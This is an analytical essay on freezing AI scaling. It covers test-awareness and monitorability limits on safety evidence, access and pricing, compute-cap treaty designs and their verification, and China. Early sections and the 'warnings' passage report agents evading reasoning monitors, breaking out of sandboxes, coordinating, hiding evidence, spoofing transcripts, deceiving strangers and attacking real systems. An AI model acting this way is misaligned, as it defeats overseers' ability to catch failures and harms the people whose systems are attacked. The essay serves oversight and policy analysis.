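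Monitorability is a separate problem. Developers can have a second model check a frontier model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but in September OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. In November, it reported that GPT-6.2 Astra evaded this kind of monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests. The trend alarms Mowshowitz, but he thinks monitors that see both a model's reasoning and its actions could still, for now, catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

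Other records can mislead too. According to noze, 7% of the transcripts METR's team examined after the July attack were spoofed, so a reviewer who read only those would have got a false account.

A good test result is less useful if the model recognises that it is being tested, because it may act differently outside the test. The result is also less useful if the model is hard to monitor, because it may have failed without anyone noticing. Poor monitorability also weakens the protection that remains after release. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, OpenAI describes several layers of defence: it contains models during research, tests and closely monitors them when its own staff use them, and guards against misuse and misbehaviour once customers have them. These layers work best when they fail for different reasons, but a model that recognised tests and hid its reasoning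 would weaken several at once.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose that a developer runs 10,000 independent tests and sees no failure. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)^10,000. The highest rate that is still compatible with the record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)^10,000 = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/10,000

If customers start 30,000 runs a day, as many as 9 a day could fail. The true number may be zero, and most failures would probably be trivial. But to be equally confident of no more than one failure a year, on average, the developer would need about 33 million clean tests.

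The calculation assumes that the model behaves in tests as it does in use and that testers notice every failure. Suppose instead that it recognises a share *a* of the tests and always behaves well in those, and that monitors catch only a share *c* of the failures in the rest. If *n* is the number of tests, the bound becomes

*p* ≈ 3 / (*n* × (1 − *a*) × *c*)

| Tests the model recognises | Failures that monitors catch | Possible failures a day |
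|---|---|---|
| None | All | 9 |
| 43% | All | 16 |
| 43% | Half | 32 |
| 99% | All | About 900 |
| All | Any share | No limit |

The 43% is Anthropic's figure for Mythos 5.2, used here only as an illustration, since it doesn't measure how often the model behaves well *because* it has recognised a test. The table shows that moderate awareness only partly reduces the value of testing. A clean record becomes worthless only when the model recognises nearly every test, and then more tests of the same kind don't help.

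Experience after release can make up for some of the limits of testing. Customers run a model far more often than testers do, and the model is less likely to mistake their requests for a test. A long record of ordinary use could therefore be better evidence of safety than any laboratory result, if people can still tell when something has gone wrong.

The assumption that failures are independent is also doubtful for agents. The 1,200 agents at OpenAI should have been separate trials, but once they could share findings, one agent's discovery became available to hundreds of others. A developer who expects at most nine scattered failures a day might see none for months and then several hundred together. The second pattern is much more dangerous even though the average is the same, because a company can clean up after nine isolated mistakes more easily than it can stop a coordinated attack.

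### Faults fixed early, or warnings

People who are less worried about today's models can point out that these failures did little damage given how many there were. The British runs caused no known harm, and the worst incident happened while a developer was testing models with reduced safeguards. Developers then fixed the problems they found. The institute no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests, and Anthropic has stopped, at least temporarily, many of its own tests that gave models internet access. Anthropic has also postponed pretraining its next model to improve its safeguards. Most importantly, Mythos 5.2 is more capable than Mythos 5 but broke out of the sandbox less than a tenth as often, so misbehaviour does not always increase with ability.

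Others see these incidents as warnings and expect worse failures as models improve. In reporting its incident, the institute said that harm can now come from capable agents that exceed their authority inside a laboratory, as well as from people who misuse public models. Agents worked together in the hundreds for days, hid evidence and deceived strangers, which less capable models couldn't have done. The incidents continued after July, and UNIAN reports that in recent months agents have increasingly left their test environments and attacked real systems, including those of Australia's health ministry and some US government departments.

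The two accounts agree about most of what happened but disagree about whether fixing a failure removes its cause or only the form in which developers first noticed it. The falling breakout rate favours the optimists, but it comes from a test that Anthropic designed after it knew what to look for, or at least from the kind of test that any developer would now train its models to pass. Fewer unanticipated failures would be a better sign.

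The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to investigate serious cases of misbehaviour. They would try to find out whether particular training runs had rewarded the misbehaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's fix addresses the cause. A full investigation could take weeks or months, and the company may well have released another model by then.

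## Whether giving everyone powerful AI requires more scaling

People who share these doubts about safety may still think it would be unfair to stop scaling. A few companies own the best models, and most of the world has gained little from them so far. If development stopped now, ordinary people might never get AI that could change their lives.

### Superintelligence for everyone

Zuckerberg has made this case most fully. In *Personal Superintelligence*, a July 2025 letter, he wrote that superintelligence was in sight and that Meta wanted everyone to have their own, which would know them well and help them pursue their goals. He contrasted this with the aim of others in the industry who, he said, wanted to automate all valuable work centrally and leave humanity living on a "dole".

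Mark Zuckerberg went further in August 2026, in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. Each person would have an agent that worked around the clock on their health, career and finances, and a tutor with doctorate-level knowledge of every subject. Billions of people could use free versions, and an auction would set the price of extra computing power. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, report that the letter came out days after a Meta model had hacked another company.

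Zuckerberg bases his argument for safety on a balance of power. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when in the wrong. If everyone had one, he thinks, courts would be fairer than they are today. He expects the same of business and cybersecurity. So he opposes rules that would delay American releases by even a month, and thinks the most dangerous outcome would be leading companies training powerful models and keeping them for themselves.

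In their statement for OpenAI, Altman and Brockman also talk about empowerment, but conclude that it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI". They say that human empowerment is a reason both to build AI and to limit how far it exceeds people. They would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control.

### Two different aims

"Powerful AI for everyone" could mean giving everyone what the best-equipped users have now, or giving everyone something much stronger than anyone has now. Only the second aim requires more scaling by definition.

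The balance-of-power argument mostly supports sharing AI widely, not scaling it further. The balance depends on how each side's AI compares with the other's. If both sides in a lawsuit use Claude Fable 5.2, neither has the better AI, just as if both had a superintelligent lawyer. Zuckerberg extends the argument to superintelligence by assuming that somebody will build it. If he is right, spreading it widely may well be better than leaving it to one company or government. But that is a reason to share superintelligence once it exists, not to build it if everyone could agree not to.

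Giving everyone the same model also doesn't give them equal power, because people with more computing time can get more out of it. A company that can run a thousand agents for a week has a large advantage over someone with a free account. Zuckerberg relies on this inequality when he argues that the police and the military will stay ahead of criminals because they will have more computing power. His auction would give the extra capacity to whoever paid most. Even if both sides in a dispute had the same AI lawyer, the side that could afford far more of its time would have an advantage.

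He also wants stronger AI because it could invent things nobody can invent now. That is a better argument for scaling, but it depends much less on everyone having the model.

### How fast a fixed level of ability gets cheaper

Today's best AI can reach more people without becoming more capable. Newer chips do more work for the same money, and better software gets more answers out of each chip. Developers also use distillation, training small models on the outputs of large ones, so that a cheap model can do much of what an expensive one can. If the small model is open-weight, any company with suitable chips can sell access to it, and competition pushes the price towards the cost of running it.

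Researchers agree that prices have fallen quickly, but their estimates differ widely. Epoch AI found that the price per token of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test and the score. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell about 40-fold a year. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023. By December 2024, a small model called Phi 4 scored well above GPT-4 and cost $0.12 per million tokens.

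Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) at MIT FutureTech, a research group, estimated in *The Price of Progress* that prices fall by a factor of only 5 to 10 a year. They measured the cost of running a whole test rather than the price of a token. Reasoning models write far more tokens before they answer than older models did. If each token becomes ten times cheaper but a model writes five times as many, an answer is only twice as cheap. The MIT figure is therefore the better guide to what a user pays to get something done.

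The studies also cover different periods. Epoch AI's data run from April 2023 to March 2025. The MIT data begin in April 2024, so they miss any unusually fast falls in the technology's first years. The MIT group also had almost ten times as many models for each test.

A third estimate looks much slower. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) finds that token prices halve every 1.1 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones, so they fall by factors of about 1.9 and 1.6 a year. Du tracks prices in each tier of the market, not the price of a fixed level of ability. Models in a tier improve over time, so customers get part of the gain as better answers and only part as lower prices.

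If prices fall at the MIT group's lower rate, fivefold a year, a task that costs $10 today will cost $0.40 in two years. At the higher rate, tenfold a year, it will cost $0.10. Providing one such task a week to all eight billion people would cost about $4.2 trillion a year at today's price, roughly the size of Japan's economy, but about $166 billion at $0.40.

The MIT figures come from short-answer tests in science and mathematics and from a small sample of software problems. The software test had only 13 data points in its main sample, too few to rule out the possibility that prices hadn't fallen. The study didn't cover newer tests that require agents to work for a long time, so a week of an agent's work may not get cheaper at the same rate.

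### How much of the decline would survive a freeze

Part of the fall in prices came from new models, and a freeze might prevent those. Gundlach and colleagues separate the causes by comparing open-weight models, which sellers can't mark up much, with the market as a whole, and then dividing out the improvement in chips. On the science test, the total fall of about 5.3 times a year breaks down as

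5.3 ≈ 3.2 (algorithms) × 1.4 (chips) × 1.2 (competition)

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates a slightly lower contribution from chips, about 1.3. The table shows how the cost of a $10 task would change if only some of these improvements continued.

| What keeps improving | Yearly fall in price | A $10 task after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms, chips and competition | 5.3 times | $0.35 |
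| Algorithms and chips | 4.6 times | $0.47 |
| Chips only | 1.3 to 1.4 times | $5 to $6 |

Algorithms are by far the largest part, and the MIT group defines them broadly to include distillation, better training data, and designs that use only part of a model for each token. A company can use better serving software with a finished model, but most of the other methods require training a new one.

If a freeze banned all new training, the bottom row would be closer to the truth, because companies rarely cut the price of an existing model. Gundlach and colleagues found only one change in token price among the proprietary models in their data. In Epoch AI's list of the cheapest models at each level, almost every new low came from a newer model or a new version of an old one. The exceptions were GPT-3, whose price fell by two-thirds in ten months, and Llama 2-7B, whose price fell by about a third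 in under five months.

A total ban would probably be less bad for prices than this evidence suggests. A company that is about to release a cheaper model has little reason to discount the old one, so the old model's price can stay the same even as its cost falls. If nobody could release anything new, price would be one of the few ways left to compete.

A freeze could also forbid stronger models while still allowing smaller ones that do the same work for less. Most of the algorithmic gains could then continue, at least for a while. But they might slow at the highest level of ability the freeze allows, because a small model usually reaches a given level by learning from a larger model that already exceeds it. GPT-4's abilities became cheap while developers were building stronger models. Under a freeze, developers trying to make a cheap equivalent of Fable 5.2 would have no stronger model to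 train it with.

Tadepalli cites an estimate that developers can make a model about ten times cheaper to run, with no loss of ability, by using 10 to 100 times as much computation to train it. A low cap on the size of training runs would therefore rule out some of the models that make AI affordable.

Prices also fall at different speeds for different levels of ability. In the MIT data, the price of reaching the highest range of scores on the science test fell about 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest range fell only 1.7-fold. One possible reason is that developers make the easiest savings soon after a new level of ability appears. If so, the price of today's frontier ability would fall sharply in the first few years of a freeze and more slowly after that.

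Continued scaling does little to make the *best* AI cheap. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the top-scoring model on each test rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, because the leading models were larger and reasoned for longer. For someone on a fixed budget, scores on the science test improved only about half as fast as the headline scores. The gap was much smaller in mathematics and software. Scaling does eventually give everyone else better models, but the best ones keep getting too expensive for them. The group warns that if this trend continues, the best AI may end up with a small number of rich users and organisations.

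### Whether cheaper AI is a form of scaling

One possible objection is that making AI cheaper also risks runaway self-improvement, because a company could then afford many more automated researchers. Tadepalli's model addresses this by separating capability, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, how much of that work it does with a given amount of computing power.

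In his model, research can't keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips and people unless both improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans hold everything up. Let *a* be the share of tasks AI can do, and let σ measure how easily extra work on one task makes up for too little on another. Even with unlimited computing power, research could then go no faster than

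1 / (1 − *a*)^(1/(1 − σ))

times the speed that people would manage alone. With his σ of 0.61 and AI able to do half the tasks, the ceiling is about 6. At 80% of tasks it is about 60.

In this model, a freeze on capability that let prices fall would therefore prevent a runaway, though it could still allow a large one-off increase in the speed of research. The ceiling also depends heavily on σ, which nobody has measured for AI research, so Tadepalli takes his value from models of economic growth.

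If capability keeps improving too, efficiency matters more. Tadepalli's simulations produced a self-sustaining explosion 49% of the time, and in 80% of them efficiency was weaker than capability. So if scaling continues, the work that makes AI affordable is also the work most likely to determine whether progress becomes self-sustaining.

### How much of today's AI people use

Rodriguez's claim that people have barely begun to use the existing models has some support. Altman said in October 2025 that more than 800 million people used ChatGPT every week. That was only about a tenth of the world's population, and a weekly user may ask only a few questions.

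Businesses are adopting AI slowly too, as Mint's November column observed, and access to a model is only part of what they need. In software, for example, a programmer still has to decide what is worth building, check that it works and persuade someone to use it, and a model that writes code faster doesn't help much with those steps.

Slow adoption suggests that existing models could be used much more, but it doesn't rule out benefits from stronger ones. A company may not have adopted AI because it tried an agent and found it unreliable, in which case adoption is slow partly because the models aren't good enough. Hong's office trial also suggests that current models fall short, since none met the standard for an employee. A more dependable agent might handle the testing and planning that now slow programmers down.

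It is unclear how much reliability depends on scaling. Developers could make a model more dependable without changing its general ability, and Hendrycks proposes that they use a pause to do this. But Aguirre's arithmetic about long tasks implies that a model that makes fewer mistakes can also work alone for longer, so a strict freeze might forbid the improvement that businesses most want.

### What only stronger models could bring

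The best argument for scaling beyond today's models is scientific discovery. Making an earlier model cheaper would probably not have produced OpenAI's hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, for example. Adoption figures don't measure the potential for such discoveries, because wider use of existing models wouldn't produce results that none of them can reach.

But a discovery has to be made only once. If a stronger model found a cure for a disease, almost all patients would need only the medicine, not access to the model. A few laboratories with strict security could do the research. The case for scaling to cure disease is therefore separate from the case for giving everyone superintelligence, and in some ways it supports tighter control of the strongest models.

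In Meta's letter, Zuckerberg argues that the drug industry neglects a long tail of rare conditions and that every patient's biology is different. He says patients with capable agents could help develop treatments for themselves and organise trials faster. This is plausible for people whom medicine currently ignores. But he doesn't say which of these treatments would need superintelligence, and which people could find with a cheap version of today's models if enough of them had it.

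Aguirre would rather give existing scientists better tools. The proposal is persuasive where researchers mainly lack time or assistants, but less so for problems that researchers have failed to solve for decades.

### Power and danger spread together

Wide access to AI helps defenders. According to Meta's letter, Hugging Face used widely available open models to repair its vulnerabilities after OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Millions of small organisations have software that no security team will inspect, and cheap AI could inspect it. Zuckerberg expects AI eventually to make most of the world's code verifiably secure, which would end many kinds of attack.

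The balance works best when both sides face the same kind of problem. For example, two lawyers argue the same case, and an attacker and a defender look for the same flaw in a program, which the defender can then repair. The balance works less well against biological attacks, because a person who releases a dangerous virus doesn't have to beat anyone else's AI agent, and millions of well-meaning people with powerful AI can't make everyone immune by the next day.

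Zuckerberg concedes that biological risk calls for humility. He points out that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so, perhaps because there is little money in it. He would control the physical materials, speed up the approval of treatments, and adjust if harmful examples began to appear. Waiting for harmful examples before adjusting is sensible for risks that start small, but not if the first example could be a pandemic.

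His view of alignment also needs more support. He wants agents to share their user's goals rather than their maker's, within legal and safety limits. He argues that if billions of people come to use and scrutinise such agents, alignment with individuals must by definition have been solved. But people adopt products they can't inspect. Customers' trust in an agent shows only that it seems to serve them, and some won't notice when it doesn't.

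Open-weight models make both the benefits and the dangers harder to contain. In August 2026, Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that runs on a laptop, according to Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*. Anyone can use it privately and for free, and nobody can recall it. In 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about which models it opened. By August 2026, he thought restricting the open ecosystem would be a mistake, and he defended developers' right to train models on other models' outputs.

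Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that open-weight models trail the best models by a few months to a year. In their own data up to November 2025, open models offered the best value at low and medium prices, while closed models scored highest. If the lag holds, an open-weight model could match GPT-6 Astra's hacking skills in 2027, without the safeguards OpenAI relies on. Defenders would have until then to repair their systems.

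If the leading companies stopped scaling, open-weight developers would catch up, and within a year or so anyone might have models as strong as the best commercial ones but without the safeguards. That would fulfil the hope of giving everyone today's best AI. But if today's models are safe only because companies guard them, a freeze at this level would not stay safe for long unless governments also restricted open-weight models.

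### Whether a freeze would protect a monopoly

Restrictions like that raise the opposite worry, that a few companies could abuse their control of the best models. If only those companies may offer the best models, and nobody may build anything better, they would never face a superior rival. They could raise prices, favour their own businesses, or decide what their models may discuss. A monopoly in an ordinary technology usually ends when somebody invents something better, but here the law would forbid that.

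How likely this is depends on the rule. A ban on *exceeding* today's frontier would let newcomers train up to it, and several could probably get there quickly because the lag is short. A ban on all large training runs would protect developers that had already finished theirs from new competitors. Governments would be choosing partly between more competition under the first rule and easier enforcement under the second.

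By the MIT group's method, competition seems to cut prices by a factor of only about 1.2 a year on the science test but about 2.5 on the mathematics test. Over several years, even the lower rate adds up to a large difference for poor users. But competition can't shrink profit margins forever, so its main benefit would be to keep prices from rising again.

Continued scaling could also produce a monopoly. Few companies can afford the enormous investment that each new frontier model needs. Zuckerberg himself describes a more extreme possibility, in which a self-improving AI learns to get 100 times as much intelligence from each gigawatt. Its owner could then have more effective computing power than everyone else combined, even with a small share of the world's chips. He hopes that several companies will reach this stage at about the same time, but nothing guarantees that they will. He also hopes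 that ordinary users will continue to direct most computing power, but he admits that a company that spends too little on self-improvement will fall behind, so competition would work against this.

In Keep The Future Human, Aguirre accepts that concentrated power would remain a danger after a stop. He doubts that open weights would do much to reduce it, since Microsoft, Apple and Google still dominate operating systems despite free alternatives. He suggests publicly owned or nonprofit developers, government funds that hold shares in AI companies and pay dividends to citizens, and assistants with a legal duty to put their users first. Fist and colleagues require that any intervention not be easy to misuse, for instance by concentrating power in a few companies, and that it slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible.

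These remedies would be easier to design if models stopped changing, because a public developer would have a fixed target and a regulator could compare prices from one year to the next. They would still need governments willing to confront some of the richest companies in the world, which would have a strong incentive to defend a rule that kept out new rivals.

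## Whether a stop at today's level could be defined and kept

Governments willing to confront these companies would still have to decide what to forbid. Existing rules are often based on the size of a training run. The European Union's AI Act, for example, places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. But a company could make its AI more capable without training another large model.

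### What would have to stop

Post-training can add skills to an existing model, and better software or more computation at inference can improve its performance. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that lawmakers in the United States, the EU, Britain and China were treating pretraining as the path to more capable AI just as companies were turning to reasoning at inference.

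The philosopher Ord argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that the effect on governance depends on where companies use extra inference computation. When a customer pays for a model to think longer, the model stays the same. But a company can also run a model internally to produce worked solutions, then train the next model on the best of them. A rule that capped computation for training but not for inference could miss much of the computation used in this process.

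*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) treats limits on training, post-training and inference as separate powers that a government may need. If a dangerous model already exists, limits on training do little, and the government has to control who runs the model and for what purpose.

A ban on any model more capable than Claude Fable 5.2 would match the aim of a stop more closely, but inspectors would have to measure capability. The AI writer Nathan Lambert argues on ChinaTalk's podcast *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier. Epoch AI's index shifts when Epoch refits it, and a company could train a model to do badly on the tests. Inspectors could also test a model only after a developer had trained it. So the most detailed proposals limit what inspectors can count in advance, mainly computation and chips.

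### Four designs

Aguirre would cap the total computation in a training run at 10^27 FLOP and the speed of the computers at 10^20 FLOP a second. Nvidia's H100 chip does roughly 10^15 operations a second, so the speed limit equals about 100,000 H100s. The Berkeley statistician William Fithian told Nautilus that OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips to train GPT-6 Astra, probably for four to six months. If those chips had been H100s and had used 40% of their capacity for useful work, five months of training would come to about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Newer chips are faster, so Astra may already have passed Aguirre's limit on total computation.

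*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty written at MIRI, would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train a new one with as much computation as DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which compares eight such proposals, lists a separate MIRI cap of 10^23 FLOP on post-training. Scher and colleagues prefer a low limit because nobody knows how much computation makes a model dangerous, and they think a limit that is too high would do far more harm than one that is too low.

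The treaty would also restrict research that makes general AI more capable or helps people evade monitoring. Otherwise developers could keep building stronger models with the permitted computation. Narrow applications such as self-driving cars would be exempt. Inspectors would check that approved runs used only approved methods, and governments would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think these restrictions are feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research. The United States and China would lead the treaty, which could last for decades.

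For a quick stop within one country, the AI Futures Project suggests that companies use their computing power only to serve customers and leave any spare chips idle. It thinks the US government could require this with almost no preparation, but considers it a stopgap until there are rules under which training can resume. Companies could still build up training data for later and find ways to run existing models more cheaply. A company could also get a customer to generate training data with its model and sell the data back. To prevent this, the group would forbid companies to buy AI-generated data or to train on customers' data.

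The remaining design, the "hardwired pause", works through the chips themselves.

| Design | What it caps | What stays allowed | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre's caps | Training at 10^27 FLOP; computing speed at 10^20 FLOP a second | Smaller runs, with a licence above 10^25 FLOP | Authorities that license developers, approve large runs and keep a register of chips |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Training at 10^24 FLOP; post-training at 10^23 FLOP; research on more capable general AI | Existing models, small or approved runs, narrow AI | Inspectors in monitored data centres, and each side's intelligence agencies |
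| AI Futures Project's rule | Everything a company does with its chips except serving customers | Sale of existing models | Auditors with inside access |
| Hardwired pause | Production of chips that can train frontier models | Existing models, on chips that can only run them | Governments that monitor chip factories and register existing chips |

None of these proposals would hold AI at exactly its present level. MIRI's treaty would keep today's models in use but limit new ones to a level far below them, while Aguirre's caps might allow slightly stronger ones. Hendrycks's proposed pause on the largest training runs would also need a numerical threshold.

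### How the hardwired pause would work

More than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other universities proposed the hardwired pause in a working paper in early October 2026. It would last about ten years, with both the United States and China taking part. Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, two of the authors, describe these steps:

1. Governments stop the production of chips that can train frontier models.
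2. They find and register the existing training-capable chips, and inspectors verify that the owners aren't using them for training.
3. Factories make inference-only chips instead, which run finished models efficiently but restrict operations that training needs.
4. As these chips become plentiful, governments retire the old ones.

Training needs operations that running a finished model doesn't, because the chip has to work backwards from each error to find out how every parameter contributed to it. Designers could go further and make chips that accept only approved models, or build one model's parameters into the circuits. Such chips are a poor investment while a better model comes out every few months, but a pause would make them much more attractive.

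Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, explain why governments could control the supply of advanced chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, and shipping each machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes. ASML depends on a single German firm, Zeiss, for mirrors. This design treats advanced chips as AI's equivalent of enriched uranium, though Narayanan and Kapoor say AI has no such equivalent. Treating chips this way is reasonable as long as frontier training needs a great many of them.

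The version of the essay that Mint published acknowledges several weaknesses. Leaders may lack the patience to keep cooperating. A pause could fail if governments didn't find enough of the existing chips or didn't monitor the factories strictly. Violations would become easier to hide as training became more efficient. The companies that own the approved models could also become monopolists, as they could under any freeze. Holliday told Nautilus that the hardest part might be political will.

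Another difficulty is that inference-only chips, which are meant to run AI models but not train them, aren't ready. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, rate them as moderately feasible and estimate that they need one to four more years of work. They warn that some of today's inference chips could probably be adapted for training without much effort, so designers would have to make the new ones deliberately bad at training. Until then, the pause would depend on inspections of ordinary chips, and Fithian says the tools for those inspections are still in development.

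Inference-only chips could also help a country cheat. During reinforcement learning, a model makes a huge number of attempts at tasks, and generating those attempts is inference. A country with many inference chips could do that part of the training openly and would need hidden training chips only to update the model. Inspectors would therefore have to monitor what the permitted chips were producing, at least in large data centres.

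### Breakout time

Breakout time is how long a party that breaks a pause would need to reach dangerous capability. Other governments need this time to notice the violation, agree on a response and carry it out. The idea comes from nuclear arms control. The 2015 agreement with Iran, for example, aimed to keep the country at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb.

A higher cap on training runs shortens the breakout time, which is how long a violator would need to reach the dangerous level. The permitted models are already closer to that level and are better at helping with the remaining research. The violator probably also has more chips, because larger permitted runs need larger data centres.

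Nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a dangerous model, but suppose it is 10^28 FLOP with present methods. A country that left the agreement with 100,000 H100s, again running at 40% of capacity, would need about eight years to train one. With a million H100s, it would need less than ten months. So the number of training-capable chips a country keeps matters as much as the cap on each run.

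Scher and colleagues accept that leaving chips in place may make breakout time too short. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding could take a country a decade or more. MIRI's treaty keeps the chips so that people can keep using AI, and relies on inspection and the threat of enforcement. The hardwired pause is an attempt to lengthen breakout time while keeping AI in use. A country that had retired its training chips could still run its models but would have to make new chips before it could train better ones.

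### How quickly a cap would wear out

A fixed cap permits stronger models every year, because better methods get the same ability from less computation. If the frontier is at *F* FLOP, the cap is at *C*, and efficiency improves by a factor of *g* a year, a permitted run can match today's frontier after

*T* = ln(*F*/*C*) / ln(*g*)

years. With the frontier at 5 × 10^26 FLOP and the cap at 10^24, the gap is a factor of 500. The table also gives results for a cap of 10^25, which another of the eight proposals uses.

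| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years until a cap of 10^24 allows today's frontier | Years for a cap of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 5.7 | 3.6 |
| 6 times | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| 16 times | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 60 times | 1.5 | 1.0 |

The rate of 3 comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, which MIRI's treaty relies on. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates from 3 to 60, and the table's 6 and 16 are values in between. The range is too wide to tell whether MIRI's cap would last a full American presidential term.

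If today's models are acceptable, a permitted training run that matches them wouldn't be a disaster. But later permitted runs could produce models more capable than the stop was meant to allow. Governments could keep lowering the compute cap, but they would then have to monitor smaller and smaller computers.

Limits on research address the cause. If they reduced the yearly gain from 3 times to 1.5 times, the cap of 10^24 would last about 15 years instead of 5.7. The cap itself might also slow progress, because researchers couldn't test new methods at full scale. But a single invention can bring a large gain. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, alone reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. At the slowest rate in the table, one more invention of that size would bring the date forward by almost two years.

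Barnett thinks governments would need some research limits for any pause longer than a few months. He points out that limits on human researchers would achieve much less if AI could do the research. Existing models would stay in service under most of these designs, so someone would have to stop people from using them to find better training methods.

### Whether inspectors could catch a violation

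Inspectors would have to make sure that known chips did only permitted work, track new chips from the factory, and find any hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten think current proposals could deal with known and new chips. Inspectors could measure a data centre's power use and network traffic, watch it with tamper-proof cameras, and rerun samples of the work its owner declared. If they still had doubts, they could cut the power and check that it stayed off. New chips are fairly easy to track because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the advanced ones.

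Hidden chips are much harder to track. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that satellites can see. One with 1,000 can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. In one test of satellite images, software recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all the smaller ones.

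Sales records help fill the gap. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. They say that if a government were deliberately hiding chips, nobody could rule out a secret site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

At 40% of capacity, 10,000 H100s could do about 10^26 FLOP in a year, which is a hundred times MIRI's cap but only a fifth of the figure used here for Astra. Inspectors could probably catch a quick attempt to pass the present frontier, but they might well miss a breach of a low cap. Fithian makes a similar point about scale, comparing a frontier run to stealing the Louvre's whole Renaissance collection rather than just the *Mona Lisa*. He adds that all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI.

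This advantage would shrink as training became more efficient. If efficiency tripled each year, a run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 11,000 in two years, close to the size at which satellites stop being reliable. If efficiency rose 16-fold each year, the run would need only about 400.

To deal with small sites, MIRI's treaty would ban groups of more than 16 H100s outside monitored buildings. Sixteen H100s would take about five years to do 10^24 FLOP, so a single group of that size could do little harm with present methods. But someone could connect many permitted groups over the internet, and researchers are getting better at training across separate sites. Barnett suggests internet providers could look for the traffic this produces, but he thinks skilled violators might be able to hide it.

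Many of the tools for monitoring or controlling chips aren't ready. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 of them. Cloud companies already keep useful records, and software can recognise training with 95% accuracy when nobody is trying to fool it, but researchers haven't systematically tested it against deliberate evasion. The tools a treaty would need most are among the least developed, including secure meters that count a chip's operations and cryptographic proof of what it has trained. Ansari cites an estimate that such on-chip controls would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough.

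Until then, inspectors would need regular physical access to data centres. Ansari thinks it would be enough for the hardware to reveal tampering, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, because no chip can be completely tamper-proof. Fist and colleagues want governments to speed up this work now.

Limits on research are harder to verify than limits on training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that checks on chips cover only the chips inspectors can monitor. A secret laboratory could invent a better training method and use it in a secret data centre. Because inference needs relatively few chips, governments would have to monitor almost every group of chips to be confident that nobody was using AI for forbidden research.

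### Whether China would overtake the United States

The objection about China depends on whether the United States stops alone. In December 2026, the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese developers were about six to seven months behind, and would be about 13 to 14 months behind without American developers to follow. The larger estimate starts from the fact that the leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which past trends suggest is worth a lead of about 13 months. The Institute for Progress estimates that Chinese companies make up about half of that lead by training on the outputs of American models. They also save money by waiting for training data to get cheaper and by copying methods that American companies have already tested.

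If American companies slowed down, Chinese ones would have less to copy. ChinaTalk's article concludes that limits on computing power or AI-assisted research would use up part of the American lead but probably not all of it. Longer delays before release might preserve or widen the lead, because Chinese developers would also have to wait for new models to learn from. The AI Futures Project makes a similar argument and adds that slower American progress would leave less for spies to steal.

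This is a good answer to the claim that any slowdown hands the lead to China, but it doesn't show that a long stop by America alone would work. Chinese developers could use existing American models to catch up in about seven months, then continue on their own, though more slowly. Scher and colleagues estimate the benefit of a purely American pause at around six months. They think a pause binding only the two countries would probably last a couple of years before another developer caught up.

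The estimates are also uncertain, because there is little evidence on how much Chinese companies gain from American models' outputs, and the amount may be changing. Anthropic says that hiding its models' full reasoning and blocking suspicious requests may have cut the amount of data copiers collect by 90% to 99%, though it expects them to find ways around these measures. If the measures work, China already depends less on following American models than it did, and an American slowdown would slow China less.

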